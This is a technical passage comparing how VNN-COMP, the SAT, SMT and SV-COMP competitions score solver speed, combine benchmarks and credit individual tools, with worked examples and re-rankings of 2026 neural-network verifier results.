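After dealing with wrong answers, organisers still have to compare tools that solve different numbers of problems at different speeds, then combine the results from many benchmarks into one ranking. VNN-COMP ignores speed and gives every benchmark the same weight. The older competitions make different choices at both steps, and some of these choices would change the 2026 VNN-COMP ranking.

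### One number for solved problems and speed

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the penalised average runtime with factor 2, and the lowest score wins. A solved instance counts as the time the solver took, and an unsolved one counts as twice the time limit. The main track's limit is 5,000 seconds, so each unsolved instance adds 10,000 seconds to a solver's total. Solving one more instance just before the limit lowers the total by about 5,000 seconds. The 2026 winner solved 276 instances and could have gained as much by solving each one about 18 seconds faster.

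The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) has made PAR-2 its main ranking too. Earlier editions ranked solvers by the number of definitive answers and used total time only to break ties, and the organisers keep this as a secondary ranking. They announced the change without giving a reason. One argument for it is that a solver that becomes ten times faster gains nothing under the old ranking unless it is tied with another solver.

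The two approaches can rank tools differently even on a benchmark of four instances, each with a 100-second limit. Suppose tool A solves three instances in 10 seconds each and fails on the fourth, while tool B solves all four in 60 seconds each.

| Scoring rule | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-2 | (3 × 10 + 200) / 4 = 57.5 s | 60 s | A |
| Solved instances | 3 | 4 | B |
| VNN-COMP since 2023 | 30 points, score 75 | 40 points, score 100 | B |
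| VNN-COMP 2022, with a time bonus | 36 points, score 80 | 45 points, score 100 | B |
| Solved within 24 seconds | 3 | 0 | A |

A would lose its PAR-2 lead to B if the factor were 2.2 instead of 2, or if the limit were 110 seconds instead of 100, because A's score would rise to 62.5. Somebody who has to certify all four properties needs B, while somebody who screens thousands of properties may prefer A. The best plan is to stop A after 10 seconds and run B on any instance A hasn't solved, which solves all four in a total of 100 seconds.

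### Speed as a tie-breaker

SMT-COMP and SV-COMP put solved problems ahead of speed. Winterer and colleagues rank the solvers in an SMT-COMP division by fewest errors, then most solved instances, then least wall-clock time, and finally least CPU time. They use PAR-2 only to decide whether a derived solver has improved enough on its base solver. SV-COMP ranks verifiers by points and breaks ties in favor of the verifier that used less CPU time on the tasks that earned it points. Ties are rare in categories with thousands of tasks, so speed seldom affects a medal.

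SMT-COMP has a separate prize for speed. Its main track also includes a score computed with a time limit of 24 seconds, a fiftieth of the normal limit. This shows which solvers answer quickly and leaves the main ranking unchanged.

SMT-COMP and SV-COMP also score the two kinds of answer separately. SMT-COMP has one score for satisfiable instances and another for unsatisfiable ones. SV-COMP has ranked tools on finding bugs for years, and in 2026 Beyer and Strejček added a ranking that counts only claims that a program is correct. VNN-COMP publishes the numbers of sat and unsat answers but gives no award for either. In 2026, n2v ranked fourth in sat answers (1,045) but tenth in unsat answers (632). A user who saw only its overall rank, eighth, wouldn't know that it is good at finding counterexamples and much weaker at proofs.

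### The time bonus that VNN-COMP dropped

In 2021 and 2022, VNN-COMP gave two extra points to the fastest tool on each solved instance and one to the second fastest, on top of the usual ten. The organisers treated all times under one second as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so several tools could receive the full bonus.

Because of the two-point speed bonus, a tool that solved every instance without ever being among the two fastest could end up with a benchmark score of only 83. In the 2021 results that Bak and colleagues report, nnenum, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 ACAS Xu instances, 138 unsat and 47 sat. Their scores were 100, 93.9 and 90.7 and differed only because of the bonus. On the image benchmark cifar2020, α,β-CROWN solved 190 instances and OVAL 187, but OVAL won by 2,209 points to 1,996 because it was fastest on 174 instances and α,β-CROWN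 on only 43.

The bonus also depended heavily on how the organisers corrected for startup time. At first they subtracted a single startup time per tool, but ERAN took 3.7 seconds to start on the CPU and 7.1 seconds with the GPU, so each of its GPU runs looked 3.4 seconds slower than it was. When the organisers used a separate startup time for each mode, ERAN's overall score rose from 581.1 to 643.4. This moved it past OVAL, which helps explain why the two shared third place.

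The bonus ended in 2023. Brix and colleagues write in their report on that edition that all tools with a correct answer within the time limit now receive the same points, but they don't explain why. Plausible reasons are the startup problem and that the bonus directly compared running times on GPU and CPU machines. Ladner and colleagues confirm that there was no bonus in 2026 either.

Without the bonus, developers have little reason to make a tool faster once it finishes within the limit. Ten tools proved the second ACAS Xu instance of 2026 within the 116-second timeout, and each received ten points. PyRAT took 1.3 seconds, α,β-CROWN 1.7, Vibecheck 3.6, NNV 19.3 and SobolBox 66.8. The extra time burdens the organisers and future users, but it doesn't affect the score.

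### What PAR-2 would need in VNN-COMP

In the SAT Competition's main track, every instance has the same time limit. In VNN-COMP's regular track, the average timeout ranges from 20 seconds on safeNLP to 20 minutes on VGGNet16. If the organisers added up the times and counted each unsolved instance as twice its timeout, an unsolved VGGNet16 instance would add 2,400 seconds on average and an unsolved safeNLP instance 40. One failure on VGGNet16 would then count as much as 60 on safeNLP.

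Dividing each time by its timeout would remove this imbalance. A solved instance would then score between 0 and 1 and an unsolved one would score 2, with lower scores being better. In the example above, A would score 0.575 and B 0.6. The organisers could average these scores within each benchmark and then across benchmarks.

The result would still depend on the timeouts, which the proposers choose. Suppose the proposer of the four instances set a limit of 200 seconds and A still failed on the fourth. B's score would fall to 0.3 and A's to 0.5375, so B would win easily. Under the current rules, a longer timeout can only help a tool that needs the extra time, but with PAR-2 it would also change the order of tools whose answers stayed the same. Since several proposers also enter tools, the organisers would probably have to set the timeouts themselves, or at least fix a rule for them.

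Hardware is less of an obstacle to PAR-2 scoring than it seems, because the machines cost about the same per hour, so a score in seconds is also a score in dollars. Like the equal-price rule, the score would depend on Amazon's prices.

Startup time would matter more than it does now. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues measured a startup overhead of 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 10.9 seconds for ACT. Using uncorrected times would add 0.5 to ACT's cost on every safeNLP instance it solved. The organisers already subtract the overhead from the published times, but the correction would have to be more accurate than in 2021.

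PAR-2 also has no penalty for wrong answers. The SAT Competition disqualifies a solver that gives one, and the Pseudo-Boolean Competition leaves it out of the category's ranking, so neither needs a penalty. VNN-COMP would have to add one if it adopted PAR-2. A wrong answer in VNN-COMP now loses as many points as 15 right answers earn. Under PAR-2, a right answer improves on an unsolved instance by at most two time limits. To keep roughly the same ratio, a wrong answer would have to score about 30 time limits worse than an unsolved instance.

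Adding a second ranking like SMT-COMP's 24-second score would be much easier. The organisers could count the instances that each tool solved within a tenth of the timeout. On the ACAS Xu instance above, the limit would be 11.6 seconds, which seven of the ten tools would meet. The organisers already publish every tool's time on every instance, so this would need no new runs. The main ranking would also stay the same, which seems wise until the startup correction has proved reliable.

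### Three ways to add up benchmarks

A competition with 24 benchmarks of very different sizes needs to correct for size when it scores solved instances. If it only counted them, safeNLP would make up almost a third of the possible score, because it has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track. The three competitions that combine many categories all correct for size, each with a different formula.

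VNN-COMP scores a tool on each benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points on that benchmark. The overall score is the sum of these percentages over all benchmarks.

SV-COMP weights categories equally, however many tasks they contain. It divides a verifier's score in each category by the number of tasks in that category, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the average number of tasks per category. For example, a verifier that scores 100 in a category with 100 tasks and 450 in a category with 900 tasks gets a combined score of (1 + 0.5) × 500 = 750. Simply adding the scores would give 550.

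**SMT-COMP** gives a solver a score of (n/N)² · log₁₀ N for a division in which it solved n of N instances, and −2 · log₁₀ N if it made any error there. Winterer and colleagues explain that the square favours solvers that finish nearly everything in a division, so that a solver can't catch up by entering many divisions and doing badly in them. The logarithm is a compromise that makes a division with 10,000 instances count four times as much as one with 10. Without it, the two would count equally, and multiplying by N instead would make the larger one count a thousand times as much.

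The formulas can produce three different results from the same data. Suppose there are two benchmarks with 100 instances each, one hard and one easy. Tool C solves 5 hard instances, the most of any tool, and 99 easy ones. Tool D solves 4 hard instances and 100 easy ones, so both solve 104 in total.

| Formula | Tool C | Tool D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP: divide by the best tool | 100 + 99 = 199 | 80 + 100 = 180 | C wins |
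| SV-COMP: divide by the number of tasks | (0.05 + 0.99) × 100 = 104 | (0.04 + 1) × 100 = 104 | tie |
| SMT-COMP: square and logarithm | 0.005 + 1.960 = 1.965 | 0.003 + 2 = 2.003 | D wins |

In VNN-COMP, the benchmark where the best tool solves 5% is worth 100 points, the same as the one a tool solves completely. One instance is therefore worth 20 points in the hard benchmark and 1 point in the easy one. A good argument for this is that a benchmark that is hard for everyone shows where progress is possible, and a formula that divides by the number of tasks would give it almost no weight. SMT-COMP's square favors easy benchmarks the most. C's extra instance in the hard benchmark is worth about 0.002 points, while D's extra instance in the easy one is worth 0.04.

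A less obvious drawback of VNN-COMP's formula is that the order of two tools can depend on a third. Suppose that, on the same two benchmarks, tool P solves 50 and 30 instances and tool Q solves 30 and 48. P scores 100 + 62.5 = 162.5 and Q scores 60 + 100 = 160, so P is ahead. Then a specialised tool enters that solves all 100 instances of the first benchmark and none of the second. P's score falls to 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 and Q's to 30 + 100 = 130, so Q is now ahead. This can't happen with SV-COMP's formula, because it divides by the number of tasks, which doesn't depend on who enters.

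### The 2026 ranking under the three formulas

The 2026 results are far from the extreme case. The hardest regular benchmark by this measure was Challenging Certified Training, where α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances, or 63%. Dividing by the best tool's result instead of the number of instances makes each instance in this benchmark count about 1.6 times as much.

The table applies the other two formulas to the results that Ladner and colleagues publish for the regular track. The fourth column divides each tool's points by the points available on the benchmark. It gives every benchmark equal weight and counts negative totals as zero, as VNN-COMP does.

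| Tool | Instances solved | VNN-COMP score | Divided by number of instances | SMT-COMP's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 2,344.0 | 2,215.6 | 35.5 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 2,278.6 | 2,161.3 | 38.7 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,813.6 | 1,743.2 | 28.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,725.5 | 1,651.3 | 17.4 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,149.5 | 1,113.3 | 16.7 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1,055.5 | 1,035.5 | 12.0 |
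| Bright | 2,048 | 1,000.5 | 960.3 | 18.2 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 984.5 | 953.9 | 13.0 |

Dividing by the number of instances does not change the order of these eight tools in 2026. Vibecheck ranks first under SMT-COMP's formula because α,β-CROWN made a single error, on SoundnessBench. That error changes the benchmark's contribution to α,β-CROWN's score from about +1.7 to −3.6, and without it α,β-CROWN would have won with 40.8. NeuralSAT loses 9.6 points for its errors on safeNLP and SoundnessBench and drops behind Bright.

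It is debatable whether a tool should lose first place for one error in 3,165 answers. Under SMT-COMP's reasoning, any error makes a solver untrustworthy for the whole division. Applying that reasoning in VNN-COMP would be harsh, because the error there may be a rejected counterexample file.

The margin between the first two tools also depends on few instances. α,β-CROWN led Vibecheck by 65.4 points, and more than half of that lead (38.9 points) came from finding 14 more counterexamples (36 against 22) in traffic-sign recognition, a benchmark with 45 instances. On safeNLP, 14 instances would have been worth 1.3 points. VNN-COMP gives all benchmarks equal weight, so each of the 12 instances in cersyve is worth 8.3 points, 90 times as much as an instance in safeNLP. SMT-COMP's logarithmic weighting would give safeNLP 2.8 times the weight of cersyve, which seems a reasonable compromise.

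### The reward for breadth

A tool that doesn't enter a benchmark gets zero points for it, so a tool that supports many kinds of network has an advantage. For example, Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU and has results on 11 benchmarks, while NNV has results on 19. Bright scored at least as well as NNV on each of its 11 benchmarks, with a total of 1,000.5 points against 810.7. But NNV earned another 339 points on the other eight and finished two places ahead.

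Some of those 339 points came from modest results. NNV received 7.9 points for three counterexamples on Challenging Certified Training and 11.2 for nine on lsnc_relu, a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers. But it also earned the full 100 points on a benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft equipment.

FastBATLLNN is an extremely specialised tool that verifies only two-level lattice networks, for which fast algorithms exist. It could therefore compete on only one benchmark and score at most 100 points, however well it performed. It finished last of the seven tools in 2023.

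SMT-COMP has changed how it rewards breadth more than once. From 2014 to 2018 it added up each solver's scores over all the divisions it entered. In 2019 the organisers dropped this ranking because it favoured solvers that entered many divisions, and replaced it with two others. In 2025 they brought back an overall ranking alongside the other two, with the square in the formula to limit the advantage of breadth. In the table above, the square moves Bright ahead of NNV.

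One of the two rankings from 2019 is based on the biggest lead. For each division, the organisers add one to the number of instances the winner solved and divide by the runner-up's number plus one. The solver that won the division with the highest ratio ranks first overall, so a solver can win an award by being outstanding in a single division.

In VNN-COMP 2026 the top three ratios would have been:

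| Benchmark | Winner | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | Vibecheck, 53 | PyRAT, 21 | 54/22 = 2.45 |
| ViT | ACT, 200 | α,β-CROWN, 123 | 201/124 = 1.62 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | α,β-CROWN, 36 | Vibecheck, 22 | 37/23 = 1.61 |

The first result is a side effect of the error rule. α,β-CROWN solved 59 instances of SoundnessBench, more than Vibecheck, but it ranks behind every tool without errors because it made one. The second result depends on ACT's 200 unsat answers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the same properties, but possibly no other tool has confirmed the remaining 77. VNN-COMP would need better checks on unsat answers before it could give this award with confidence.

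### How much each tool adds

SMT-COMP's other ranking from 2019 is for the largest contribution. Winterer and colleagues describe the winner as the solver "that would be most missed". They calculate how much worse the virtual best solver, which matches the best entrant on every instance, would perform without a given solver.

In the example with tools A and B, the virtual best solver takes 10 seconds on each of the first three instances and 60 on the fourth, 90 seconds in total. Without B it solves three instances instead of four, so B's contribution is 25%. Without A it still solves all four, but its total time rises to 240 seconds. A therefore contributes nothing to the number of solved instances, but its contribution by time is 1 − 90/240 = 62.5%. SMT-COMP ranks solvers by their contribution to the number of solved instances and uses time only to break ties. It excludes solvers that made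 errors in the division and ignores divisions with fewer than three sound solvers.

In VNN-COMP's published totals, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances. The virtual best solver, which takes the best entrant's result on each instance, could therefore solve at most 6.6% more instances than α,β-CROWN alone, though it might solve them faster. Most of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve are in ViT (77), CIFAR-100 (40) and CORA (28).

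Contributions calculated in this way can badly underrate similar tools. On lsnc_relu, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, 68 unsat and 12 sat. The only other tools with correct answers were NNV, which found nine counterexamples, and PyRAT, which found eight. If only one of the two leaders had competed, it would still have solved every instance, so each has a contribution of zero. If neither had competed, no tool would have proved any of the 68 unsat instances.

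The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this problem. It is a tool's average credit over all possible orders in which the tools could arrive, where each tool gets credit for the instances that no earlier tool had solved. When the score is the number of solved instances, this amounts to splitting the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it. On lsnc_relu, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck get 34 instances each from the unsat answers. They also share the 12 sat instances with NNV and PyRAT, which adds almost four each. The Shapley values are therefore about 37.7 for each of the two leaders, 2.5 for NNV and 2 for PyRAT, and they add up to the 80 solved instances.

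Under the Shapley value, a copy of a tool takes credit away from the original. If somebody had entered a renamed copy of Vibecheck, the three tools would each have got a third of the credit for the 68 unsat instances. Shapley scoring therefore needs rules on derived tools, which VNN-COMP doesn't have.

Both measures also give the most credit for answers no other tool has, and wrong unsat answers are often among them. On ViT in 2023, the unsound Marabou would have had a contribution of 121 of the 200 instances, or 60.5%. SMT-COMP would have ignored the benchmark because only two tools took part. In 2026, six tools had results on ViT, so this safeguard would not apply, and up to 77 of ACT's answers would count as its own contribution.

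Sat answers are safer because the organisers check every counterexample. Traffic-sign recognition suits such a measure best, because every correct answer on it in 2026 was a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, so α,β-CROWN alone solved at least 13 instances.
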